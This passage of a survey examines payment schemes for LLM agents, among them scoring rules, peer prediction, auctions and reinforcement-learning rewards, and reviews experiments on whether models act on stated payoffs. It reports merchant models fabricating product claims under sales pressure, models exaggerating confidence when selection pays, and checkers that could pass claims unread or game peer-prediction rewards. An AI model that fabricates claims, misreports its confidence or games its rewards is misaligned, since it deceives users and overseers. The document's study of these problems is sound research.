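| Error of the reports (Brier loss) | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

The calculator increased exaggeration under the plain Brier score, where exaggerating earns more, and almost eliminated it under the other two rules. Boutilier's simpler rule did better than the full mechanism on most of these measures. The experiment mainly shows that the models usually pick one of the largest numbers in a table, not that they work out that honest reports earn more.

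### What the pivot charge adds

In the remaining experiments, software chose the reports that maximised each agent's expected payoff. These replays show how each rule affects agents that respond perfectly to it, but not how models behave. On the web queries, the quality of the selected documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.274 when only the selection benefit counted, 0.328 with a Brier score added, and 0.452 with the full mechanism. Honest reports gave 0.453.

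Without the Brier score, the pivot mechanism reached 0.379. It gives agents no reason to prefer the true probability over others that lead to the same ranking. An agent that believed the probability was 0.165 earned the same from any report between 0.01 and 0.36. In 50 artificial cases close to a cutoff, selection alone led to manipulation every time, adding a Brier score cut this to 28 per cent, and the full mechanism cut it to zero.

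Better-calibrated models don't solve the problem. DeepSeek's confidence was the most accurate of the three models', with a Brier loss of 0.138 against more than 0.5 for the others, but under the plain Brier score its optimal reports were the furthest from its beliefs (0.668 against about 0.2). Zhou and colleagues warn against attributing this to the models' character, because the gain from misreporting depends on how far a belief lies from the cutoff. When the agents discussed their confidence first, the average Brier loss fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected documents also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. Strategic reports under the plain Brier score lowered quality further to 0.301. The full mechanism only brought it back to 0.364, because it makes reports honest but doesn't improve the beliefs behind them.

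In the second task, six specialist agents diagnosed the causes of 50 database faults and competed for two places. The selected diagnoses included the right one in 50 per cent of cases with the benefit alone, 62.7 per cent with a Brier score and 90.7 per cent with the full mechanism. For faults with two causes, the top-ranked diagnosis was right 48 per cent of the time with the Brier score and every time with the full mechanism.

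When agents maximised their payoffs perfectly, deducting the benefit and paying a Brier score worked just as well without the pivot charge, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The charge helps when agents make mistakes. It nearly doubled the average amount an agent would lose by changing the selection, from 0.335 to 0.646. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the calculated payoffs, agents changed the selection in 11.2 per cent of cases with the charge and 18.6 per cent without it. Multiplying the simpler rule's score by about eight closed the gap, but also multiplied the variance of the score payments by about 64.

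### A small error in the benefit, and rare audits

In these experiments selection was worth 1 unit, so a platform that misjudges this value by 5 per cent leaves 0.05 of the benefit undeducted, as in the worked case above. The share of queries where the selection was the same as under honest reports fell from 100 per cent to 46.5 per cent with the full mechanism and to about 15 per cent with Boutilier's rule.

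The inequality explains both the damage and the difference. Under Boutilier's rule, an agent within 0.22 of the cutoff can gain by crossing it. With the pivot charge, an agent that takes second place from a better candidate also loses about 0.63 for each unit of the gap, so crossing pays only if

$$0.05>0.63d+d^2,$$

which limits the range to about 0.07. With six agents competing for two places, someone will often be that close. A department that can't say within 5 per cent what selection is worth to an analyst should expect many of its rankings to be wrong under either rule.

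Auditing only some claims also makes payments more variable, because dividing by the audit probability keeps the expected payment the same but concentrates it in fewer cases. An analyst that would earn 80 cents for every claim under full auditing gets \$8 for one claim in ten if the department audits 10 per cent of them. In the experiments, auditing at this rate raised the variance of payments to 15.4 times its level under full auditing for web search and 30.1 times for the database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the platform audited none of the six agents. The theorem allows this because it assumes agents are risk-neutral, but a small developer with bills to pay may not be. Planted errors avoid the problem because the department can score every report on them.

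### Sharing the joint result

Instead of paying for individual reports, the department could pay every component according to how the purchase turns out. Components that all gain from a good decision have less reason to mislead one another, but they also have a reason to leave the work to others.

Suppose it costs the retriever and the analyst \$3 each to do their jobs properly. The decision is worth \$12 to the department if both do, \$8 if only one does and \$2 if neither does. If they split the value equally and both work, each earns \$6 minus the \$3 cost, or \$3. Either could earn \$4 by shirking while the other works, so at least one of them will shirk.

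No other split can fix this. When one of them shirks, the value falls by \$4, so their shares can fall by only \$4 in total. Nobody can tell from the value who shirked, so deterring both would require each to lose at least \$3, or \$6 between them.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this difficulty is general when effort can vary continuously. Border's (2004) lecture notes of the same title give the full proof. At the most efficient level of effort, a member who does slightly less saves about as much as the team loses, say $\varepsilon$. To deter all $n$ members, a loss of $\varepsilon$ must reduce each member's share by at least $\varepsilon$, or $n\varepsilon$ in total. But a team that always shares out exactly what it produces can reduce the shares by only $\varepsilon$ in total.

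The department can fix this by withholding money from the team when the decision falls short. If it pays each component \$4 when the decision is worth \$12 and nothing otherwise, a component that shirks saves \$3 and loses \$4. Holmstrom concludes that firms need someone outside the team to run such a scheme. The department can run it because it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, but a group of developers who split a fixed fee among themselves can't. But the department has to learn what the decision was worth, and there is also an equilibrium in which neither component works, since one working alone can't reach \$12.

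Groves payments also need outside money, because they make each agent bear the full loss it causes. Zhou and colleagues leave open how to balance their mechanism's budget. Their database replay includes a cruder reward that pays each agent the difference between the joint result with and without its work. Under this reward, selections improved and included the right diagnosis 82.7 per cent of the time, but reports were as exaggerated as under the plain Brier score. Paying for contribution may therefore be enough for a department that only wants good selections, but not for one that also relies on the stated probabilities.

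### When later stages can see earlier ones

In Holmstrom's model, team members act without seeing each other's effort, but in a pipeline the analyst can often tell whether the retriever has searched properly. According to *Efficiency in sequential partnerships* (Strausz, 1999), teams whose later members can observe earlier members' effort can divide all their output among themselves and still work efficiently, even if no outsider can verify what the later members saw. The paper's sharing rule makes efficient work the only equilibrium outcome and is robust to noise, sabotage and coalitions.

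The two components can show how observation helps, with an invented rule that always pays out the full value.

| Value of the decision | Retriever gets | Analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| \$12 (both work) | \$6.00 | \$6.00 |
| \$8 (one works) | \$5.50 | \$2.50 |
| \$2 (neither works) | \$1.00 | \$1.00 |

If the retriever has worked, the analyst earns \$3 after costs by working and \$2.50 by shirking, so it works. If the retriever has shirked, the analyst would lose 50 cents by working and earn \$1 by shirking, so it shirks too. The retriever can foresee this, so it works, because it earns \$3 after costs by working and \$1 by shirking.

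The threat that the analyst will stop working keeps the retriever honest. Training the analyst to read every file carefully, whatever it is paid, would remove that threat, and the retriever could then shirk and collect \$5.50. Under this scheme, an agent that works carefully regardless of its payoff gives the agent before it a reason to shirk.

### Paying each stage for its improvement

Market scoring rules, which Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets, pay stages in sequence for the information they add. The department keeps one public forecast. Each stage may change it, and when the outcome is known, each earns the score of its own forecast minus the score of the one before. With the logarithmic rule, a stage that changes the probability of what actually happened from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$ earns

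$$\log q_t-\log q_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the forecast probability that the certificate is valid starts at 50 per cent. The retriever raises it to 70, and the analyst to 80. If the certificate is valid, the retriever earns 0.34 and the analyst 0.13. If it isn't, they lose 0.51 and 0.41. The intermediate forecasts cancel out in the total, so only the first and last affect the department's bill. With a starting forecast of 50 per cent, the bill can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however many stages take part.

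A stage can't change the score it starts from, so if it reports only once, it does best by reporting honestly. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) sets out the conditions: participants report in a fixed order, each reports once, and they influence the others only through that report. A simple pipeline meets these conditions almost automatically.

When a pipeline sends work back for revision, a stage can report more than once. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, note that honesty is best for traders only if they ignore how their reports affect their profit from later trades. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the pieces of information fit together. If each stage has its own noisy indication of the same fact, honest reporting is an equilibrium even when a stage reports twice. But suppose a certificate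 counts only if the signature is genuine and the factory is the right one, and different stages know these unrelated facts. The stage that knows about the signature can profit by misleading the other stage, working out the second fact from that stage's report, and then correcting the forecast.

These rules assume that stages care only about their scores. If they also care which supplier the department chooses, every stage has the banquet hall problem. Boutilier finds that deducting the benefit isn't enough in a sequence, because a later stage may overturn the decision an earlier one expected to cause. Under his adapted rule, the department must add a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of stages, even if they all want the same decision.

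### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Market scoring rules need an outcome, which the department may not see for months. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace it with the forecast of the last participant. After each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last $k$ participants receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

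$$\sum_i r_i\log\frac{q_{t,i}}{q_{t-1,i}},$$

where $r_i$ is the final forecast for outcome $i$, and $q_{t,i}$ and $q_{t-1,i}$ are the participant's own forecast and the previous one.

The last participant has seen all the earlier reports, so its forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth. A participant that honestly reports 80 per cent expects later information to move the forecast up or down, but to leave it at 80 on average. Participants are still tempted to exaggerate, because agreeing on a near-certain forecast pays more than agreeing on a doubtful one, and the last participant may believe the exaggeration. A single report affects the final forecast less when more independent information arrives in between. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium once $k$ is large enough. If everyone repeats the current forecast, they all earn nothing, which is less than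 they would earn in the honest equilibrium. However, the model leaves out the cost of effort.

When participants have two possible observations and are right 80 per cent of the time, the formula requires a $k$ of at least six, so the purchasing department would need at least seven participants to score anyone. Its three components would all receive the flat fee and have no reason to be accurate.

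*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls "self-resolving market" a misnomer, since the design is closer to sequential peer prediction. Like peer prediction, the design is vulnerable to shared errors, because the proof requires participants' observations to be independent given the truth. If the later models all make the same mistake, an analyst that has avoided it will lose money for disagreeing with them.

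## Do language models act on payoffs stated to them?

A payment can reach a learned component in three ways. The department can state it in the component's instructions or in other text the component reads while working (its context). A developer can use the payment as a training signal that changes the model's weights. Or the money can go to the operator, who chooses the model and can replace it. Stating the payment is the easiest, since it takes one sentence in a prompt, and researchers have tested it the most.

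*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) describes a game in which players write prompts and a model with fixed weights turns each prompt into a probability for every action. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. The players choose prompts to maximise their payoffs, and the model only responds. Because players can choose only behaviours that some prompt produces, they can never do better against a given opponent than if they chose actions directly. Stating a payoff to the model is one way of wording the prompt, and experiments have to show whether the model then behaves as if it were maximising that payoff.

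### The same auction with different models

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran second-price auctions with language models as bidders. Each bidder's prompt gave it a private valuation, using the same values as the painting example: 40, 65 and 90. They ran 30 auctions with each of two models from Meta's Llama family.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
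| Bidder with the highest valuation won | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Winning bid was exactly 90 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Range of winning bids | 75–100 | 90 |
| Average shortfall from 90 | 0.93 | 0 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a proof of incentive compatibility doesn't automatically carry over to language models, and that the choice of model matters as much as the design of the mechanism. Their data support a narrower conclusion. Against truthful rivals, every bid above 65 wins at the same price, so Llama 3.1 8B's errors didn't reduce its payoff. Llama 4 Scout may have worked out that truthful bidding is dominant or just repeated the only valuation in its prompt, since either would produce a bid of 90.

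One of their observations holds regardless. Anyone who looked only at who won the auctions would have seen no difference between the two models.

In a first-price auction, the equilibrium bid is lower than the bidder's valuation (two-thirds of it with three bidders), so researchers can distinguish a model that optimises from one that repeats its valuation. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, told five models to maximise their expected profit in both kinds of auction, with valuations that changed from one auction to the next. They measured how far the bids were from the theoretical ones, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

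| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| People (reconstructed from published experiments) | 5.6% | 24.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost perfectly truthful in the second-price auction. In the first-price auction it usually bid too much, and its average error was about half what it would have been if it had bid its valuation. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that does extended reasoning before answering, got both auctions right.

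GPT-5-mini may have recognised a textbook problem, but the purchasing department's payment rule won't be in a textbook. In ascending auctions, where a bidder decides at each price whether to stay in, the model stated the dominant strategy without going through the steps, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids.

### Frontier models in unfamiliar games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, avoided familiar problems by having a program generate new card games with betting. Twelve models, told to maximise their expected chips, played more than 40,000 matches of 50 such games. The researchers could compute an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten of the models play against it.

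The five frontier models broke even, and the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1 per cent of its decisions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose an action at least as good as any alternative. For the weakest models, the share of such choices fell from 89 per cent in the easiest third of the games to 69 per cent in the hardest third. A current frontier model can therefore come very close to maximising a stated payoff, at least when it knows all the rules and has no other goal.

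A model can break even against an equilibrium opponent without playing the equilibrium itself. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so any player who always picks one of the best responses to that opponent breaks even. Equilibrium play often requires choosing at random, which the models rarely did, and the strongest model almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. An opponent who exploited this would have gained only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models. Failing to randomize could matter more for a checker, because in the equilibria of the verifier's dilemma the checker decides at random whether to check.

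The models also did better when they knew what their opponent would do. GPT-5.4 played about as well as possible when its prompt included the opponent's program, and got 81 per cent of the way from the worst response to the best when the program was hidden. Peer prediction and Myerson's trading plan both depend on what participants believe about one another, so a department that uses such a scheme may have to tell each component how the others behave.

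### Sellers that lose sales when they lie

Bluffing is part of a card game, so playing for chips doesn't test how models act when a payoff conflicts with honesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict using models that wrote product listings for competing merchants. Each model saw some of its product's true attributes, its rivals' listings, and its own sales and star rating. It was told to maximise sales over several rounds, and buyers preferred listings with more attractive attributes. The fabrication rate is the share of a merchant's added claims that the product's full record doesn't support. The four models were the open-weight Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and the commercial GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

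In a preliminary test, the fabrication rate was 63 to 80 per cent under competitive pressure, even though the models were instructed to list only genuine attributes. But one version of the prompt also gave beating competitors as a merchant's "ONLY objective", and another included the instruction "Ignore generic disclaimers". A model given conflicting instructions has to break one of them, so these rates don't show what the models do when the only instruction is to be honest.

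Yang and colleagues then added a penalty. The platform in their simulation can't check claims and sees only the rate of complaints, $D$. It gives each merchant a reputation $r$ between 0 and 1, which recovers slowly over time, and in every round it deducts

$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\;D-\tau).$$

Here $c$ sets the overall severity of the penalty, and $\tau$ is the complaint rate that the platform tolerates because satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The factor $1+\lambda r$ makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, on the assumption that buyers they mislead complain less often. With the study's values of $\tau=0.075$ and $\lambda=3.6$, a complaint rate of 7 per cent brings no penalty. At 17.5 per cent, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses $0.46c$ and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses $0.28c$. A lower reputation means fewer buyers. Honest merchants kept all their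 sales under this rule, but only 89 per cent without the tolerance.

To find out whether the models responded to the penalty, Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the market.

| Version | Penalty | Note in the merchant's context |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A general suggestion to review its approach |
| C | Yes | The same general suggestion |
| D | Yes | A note that its rating and sales had fallen after its last change |

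Merchants in B and C got their notes in the same rounds as the corresponding merchant in D. The general suggestion (A against B) and the penalty (B against C) each had almost no effect, although the merchants could see their rating and sales in every round. When the note in D stayed in the context for the rest of the run, the fabrication rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in B for the two open-weight models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the commercial ones. When the note appeared only after their rating fell, merchants went back to fabricating once it had recovered.

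Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than compliance with an instruction, but the wording of the note makes that hard to establish. The note told the merchant that whatever it had changed was hurting it, and then to "Reverse that specific change this round." If the change was an invented claim, a model that follows instructions regardless of sales would also remove it. A version with an equally direct instruction to undo the last change, but no mention of a loss, could have separated the two explanations.

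The researchers also had a model classify the merchants' written reasons. Under the penalty, 62 to 80 per cent of the reasons in version D linked a loss to the merchant's own claim, while almost none did when lying carried no penalty. But the note had already made that link, so finding it in the reasons is weak evidence about motive.

In versions A to D, the instructions omitted the fact that invented claims lower the rating, so merchants without the note had to discover it themselves. Another version included this fact in every round. The merchants then linked a loss to their own claims in 27 to 69 per cent of their reasons, but the fabrication rate stayed near 50 per cent, whereas it was 6 to 31 per cent with the note. In the preliminary test, a warning about complaints and penalties worked better on the commercial models, where fabrication fell to 48 and 43 per cent, than on Gemma (81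 per cent) and Llama (72 per cent).

If the department wants a fine to influence a checker through its context, it should probably tell the checker which verdict caused the fine and what was wrong with that verdict. A falling balance alone may have no effect.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A closer parallel to the department's checker is a model that can either answer a question or abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs $\ell$ and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $q$ should answer if $q-(1-q)\ell\ge0$, which means

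$$q\ge\frac{\ell}{1+\ell}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is at least 50 per cent sure. The threshold rises to 91 per cent with a penalty of 10 and to 99 per cent with a penalty of 100.

Varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed how often the models abstained. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67 per cent, but only 26 per cent of its decisions followed the rule for the confidence it had stated. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When software applied the rule instead, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for penalty size, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. It would still have scored higher by never answering, because its stated confidence was too high.

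The same model bid almost perfectly in both auctions, where the calculation is harder. It may have understood the tasks differently. Shah and colleagues had told the bidders that profit was their top priority, but when asked a question, the model may have assumed that its task was to answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a deep-seated tendency to do so.

A model that abstains more under a stated rule may be reacting to the wording rather than the payoffs. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models under a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected payoff only if the model is more than $t$ sure. With $t$ at 0.75, adding a line that told models to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising $t$ from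 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. In another test, the prompt gave the probability that the answer was right, and the models scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring $t$.

Frontier models respond to the size of the reward, but not enough. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as $t$ rose, but at $t = 0.75$ and $t = 0.9$ still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

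Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger response in *I-CALM*. Their prompt offered 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 per cent of the questions, down from 97, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53 to 36 per cent. Under these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70 per cent sure. Only 64 per cent of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so it was still answering too often.

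The reward for abstaining had the strongest effect, and the penalty for errors did little. A payoff-maximiser would also respond more to the reward, because adding 0.1 to it raises the threshold here by 5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the same increase in the penalty. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the penalty.

The department can test a checker the same way. If the checker becomes more careful when told of a fine, the department should then double the fine, or cut it to a tenth, and see whether the checker's behavior changes.

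### Does consistency rise with capability?

If a player that maximises expected utility prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 models on choices between pairs of outcomes. Larger models violated this condition less often, and the largest did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

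In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models, including frontier ones, choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. However, reordering the options or adding a clearly worse one could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. This affects the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent, as honest players are under some payment schemes, such as Myerson's trading plan. A scheme for language models needs to reward honesty by a large enough margin that the order of the options in the prompt can't change the decision.

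All twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees, when the prompt didn't specify an attitude to risk. A proper scoring rule assumes risk neutrality. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure, receives the Brier score in dollars and values money by its square root, a standard way to model risk aversion. The analyst's best report is about 74 per cent, because a less extreme report reduces the difference between the two possible payments. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-word choice, so a model that reasons first and is told to maximise its expected score might not behave this way. They also showed that further training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk.

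According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of tests of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that standard truthful auctions fail if a model's valuation depends on the prompt.

On balance, more capable models have more consistent preferences, most clearly in tasks with well-defined options and complete rules. But a model's preferences can be consistent without depending on the payment, as when it always prefers answering to abstaining, whatever the penalty.

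### Three ways to fail

A payment scheme can fail because the model miscalculates, because it ignores the payoff, or because it values something else. A simple formula helps to keep these apart. Suppose honesty really earns $\Delta$ more than the best lie, and a component reports honestly if

$$w\hat\Delta+h>0,$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the component's estimate of $\Delta$, $w$ is the weight it gives to the payment, and $h$ is the value it puts on honesty for its own sake (negative if it prefers the false report). The proofs about validators assume that $\hat\Delta=\Delta$, $w=1$ and $h=0$.

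A model that miscalculates has the wrong $\hat\Delta$. The weaker card players miscalculated, and so, apparently, did the merchants that Yang and colleagues told to lie only as much as the tolerated complaint rate allowed. The merchants didn't know the exact limit and far exceeded it, with fabrication rates of 47 to 77 per cent. The department can reduce such errors by doing the arithmetic itself, as Zhou and colleagues did with their calculator.

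If the payoff doesn't affect a model's behaviour, $w$ is zero and a larger payment has no effect. The quiz results seem to fit this case, since behaviour stayed the same when the penalty rose a thousandfold. It then helps if the department asks the model for its confidence and applies the threshold itself, although this depends on the confidence being honest and accurate.

A model that values something else has a nonzero $h$. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect this of Llama agents in a bargaining task where two agents divided two goods that they valued differently. The total value was 400 if each agent took all of the good it valued more, and 300 if they split both goods equally. Without a structured protocol, the agents' deals averaged about 75 per cent of the maximum, the same as an equal split. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that the agents chose even splits because they sound fair, or because training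 had made the agents too agreeable. They didn't test either explanation, and the agents may have just missed the better trade.

To measure $h$, the department would have to make lying profitable by a known amount and raise that amount until the component starts to lie. A large positive $h$ lets a payment scheme tolerate larger mistakes in setting payments. If the department misjudges the benefit of being selected and exaggeration earns an analyst 5 cents, an analyst that values honesty at 10 cents still reports what it believes. The principles in the prompt by Zong and colleagues seem to have helped in a similar way. With the payoffs unchanged, the principles made the models abstain more selectively on questions they would have got wrong.

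Announcing a payment may remove that protection. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models raised their stated confidence once they learned that selection brought a benefit, so a badly designed payment can produce worse reports than no payment.

Other values work against the scheme. A checker that prefers to agree with the analyst might have an $h$ of −10 cents when an error is obvious, so a payment that favours honesty by 5 cents won't be enough to make it report the error. Even an analyst model that values honesty might interfere, by refusing to write planted errors or adding a note that reveals the test. This is another reason for the department to plant the errors itself.

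## What happens when the payment is a training signal?

A developer can also use the payment to train the component. The model writes many reports, each report earns a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights so that reports with above-average rewards become more likely. This is reinforcement learning. If a model with weights $\theta$ writes report $y$ in situation $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the simplest version of an update is

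$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $A$ is the report's reward minus the average reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update works whether or not the model knows about the payment, and the model doesn't have to work out which report would earn the most.

A trained model can behave just like a payoff-maximiser until the rules change. Suppose a developer trains the department's checker on claims with planted errors, and it learns to read every document. The department then stops planting errors. A rational checker that is told about the change stops reading, but a checker with frozen weights reads as carefully as before. Doubling the fine also has no effect on a frozen checker unless the new amount appears in its context or the developer resumes training.

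Using the payment as a training signal offers a way around the verifier's dilemma. A rational checker needs an incentive every time it checks, but a trained one needs it only during training, when the developer can plant as many errors as it likes without putting a purchase at risk. However, the habit of checking may not carry over to documents unlike those in the training set.

### What learners converge to

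Game theorists usually judge a learning rule by its regret. After $T$ rounds, a player's regret is what the best single action would have earned minus what the player did earn:

$$\text{Reg}_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the player's action in round $t$ and $b_t$ is what the others did. A learner has no regret if $\text{Reg}_T/T$ approaches zero or less. When all players learn this way, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which nobody would have done better on average by sticking to one action. Every Nash equilibrium belongs to this set, but so do many other patterns of play.

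The game of pushing and yielding that Myerson borrows from Aumann has such a pattern. Suppose two players rotate through the three outcomes in which at least one of them yields. Each earns 4, 5 and 1 over the three rounds, an average of 3.33. Against the same opponent, always pushing would also have earned 3.33 and always yielding would have earned 3, so neither player has any regret. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices aren't independent. If each independently pushed a third of the time, both would push in one round out of nine on average, but in this rotation they never push together.

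The average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as poker. That result doesn't cover peer prediction, where both checkers gain by agreeing. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two checkers who pass every claim unread earn nothing. If one of them switched to honest checking, it would still earn nothing on average, because it would match its peer equally often on shared and unrelated claims. So neither checker has any regret, even though their reports are worthless.

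### Peer prediction between learners

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) prove in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that, under any scheme that bases payments on a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret learners never settle on honesty. In the proof, two learners agree in advance on a sequence of reports that doesn't depend on what they see, chosen so that neither regrets following it.

Their positive result needs a narrower class of learners. Two checkers examine one claim after another under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, and the deduction for chance agreement compares each checker's report with the other's report on the previous claim. A checker chooses among four options: report honestly, report the opposite of what it sees, always say "defect" or always say "pass". It keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far, and favours those with higher totals. The proof goes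 roughly like this:

1. A checker that always says "defect" earns 1 whenever its peer says "defect" and loses 1 in the following round. These amounts cancel, so its total never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The same holds for always saying "pass".
2. In every round, honest reports and opposite reports earn amounts that add up to zero. One of the two therefore always has a total of at least zero, and blind reporting can never get far ahead of it.
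3. If one checker is honest and the other reports opposites, both tend to lose, until one of them switches.
4. Sooner or later, chance gives both a large enough lead for the same one of these two options. Each then tends to earn more from it, which makes both more likely to choose it again.

With probability one, the checkers end up either both honest or both reporting the opposite of what they see. It is impossible to determine which happened by comparing their reports alone. The department could find out if it knew that most claims are sound, or if it planted one error.

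The theorem assumes that there are only two verdicts and that every claim is an independent draw from the same distribution. Agreement on a defect and agreement on a pass must each be more common than either kind of disagreement. Finally, as one option's lead $x$ grows, the chance of experimenting with any other must fall fast enough for its total over all $x$ to be finite. Multiplicative weights, a common rule, meets this condition because it gives each option a weight of $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the option's running total, so the chance of choosing an option other than the leader is at most $3e^{-\beta x}$. If the chance fell only as $1/x$, the checkers might keep occasionally choosing other options forever.

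The original version of the paper lacked the condition on experimentation. The revised version adds it and explains that the simulations don't verify the theorem because they used a distribution that violates its assumptions.

The department's earlier example also violates them. With a defect rate of 10 per cent and checkers who are right 80 per cent of the time, both checkers see a defect in 10 per cent of claims, but only the first sees one in 16 per cent. The department would have to plant errors until more than 20 per cent of claims had defects.

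The theorem also leaves out the cost of checking, which matters most at the start. If the peer is equally likely to use any of the four options, its reports carry no information about the claim. An honest check then earns nothing on average and costs 20 cents, so learners would drift towards reporting without reading. Feng and colleagues assume that learners treat the four options alike until they have earned something, but a language model already has habits from earlier training. If two checkers start out mostly honest, careful checking can earn more than it costs from the first round.

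### Learning from rare audits

In *AME*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 learning agents over 500 rounds. Much like validators, the agents face audits and can lose a stake. They represent computing providers in a market for AI-generated images. Each is a simple program, not a language model, that estimates what honest work earns and what cheating earns. It usually chooses the action with the higher estimate, but picks one at random in 30 per cent of rounds at first and in 2 per cent later.

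| Rule | Honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits and no stake | 1.2% |
| Stake, with audits of 10 per cent of tasks | 89.1% |
| The same, plus a reputation that affects future income | 95.7% |
| Stake, with audits of every task | 98.8% |

Without reputation, the condition for honesty is the same as in Proof of Sampling with no accomplices. The audit rate times the sum of the fee and the stake must exceed what a provider saves by cheating. In this simulation, cheating saves 48 per cent of the fee on average, so with an audit rate of 10 per cent, the stake must be at least 3.8 times the fee. Shi and colleagues recommend a stake of seven times the fee to allow for differences in costs.

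A player who works out this inequality has no reason to cheat once the stake is large enough, but a learner finds out about the fine only by being fined. About 1 percentage point of the remaining cheating comes from random experiments. Luck may explain part of the rest, because a provider that cheats ten times at a 10 per cent audit rate has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no audit, and its estimate of the payoff from cheating depends mainly on recent experience.

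For a risk-neutral player, a 10 per cent chance of a \$10 fine is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance of a \$100 fine. They're different for a learner, because at 1 per cent it could cheat 100 times and still have a 37 per cent chance of never being fined. Frequent small penalties should therefore train a learner more reliably than rare large ones.

### Scoring rules as rewards

Several experiments have trained language models directly on payments from the theory. Developers often reward a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a confident guess free. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence $r$, and earns

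$$y-(r-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A model that has a chance $q$ of being right and reports $r=q$ can expect $q-q(1-q)=q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model earns the most by giving its best answer and stating its actual chance of being right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get the highest score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score has a similar problem even with a reward of 1 for a right answer. A model that is 50 per cent sure then expects $0.5-\log 2\approx-0.19$ from its best answer, and zero from a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove their result for scoring rules with bounded penalties, which excludes the logarithmic rule. Stangel and colleagues (2025) use that rule in *Rewarding Doubt*, but they reward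 only the confidence attached to an answer already given, so the model can't gain by changing the answer.

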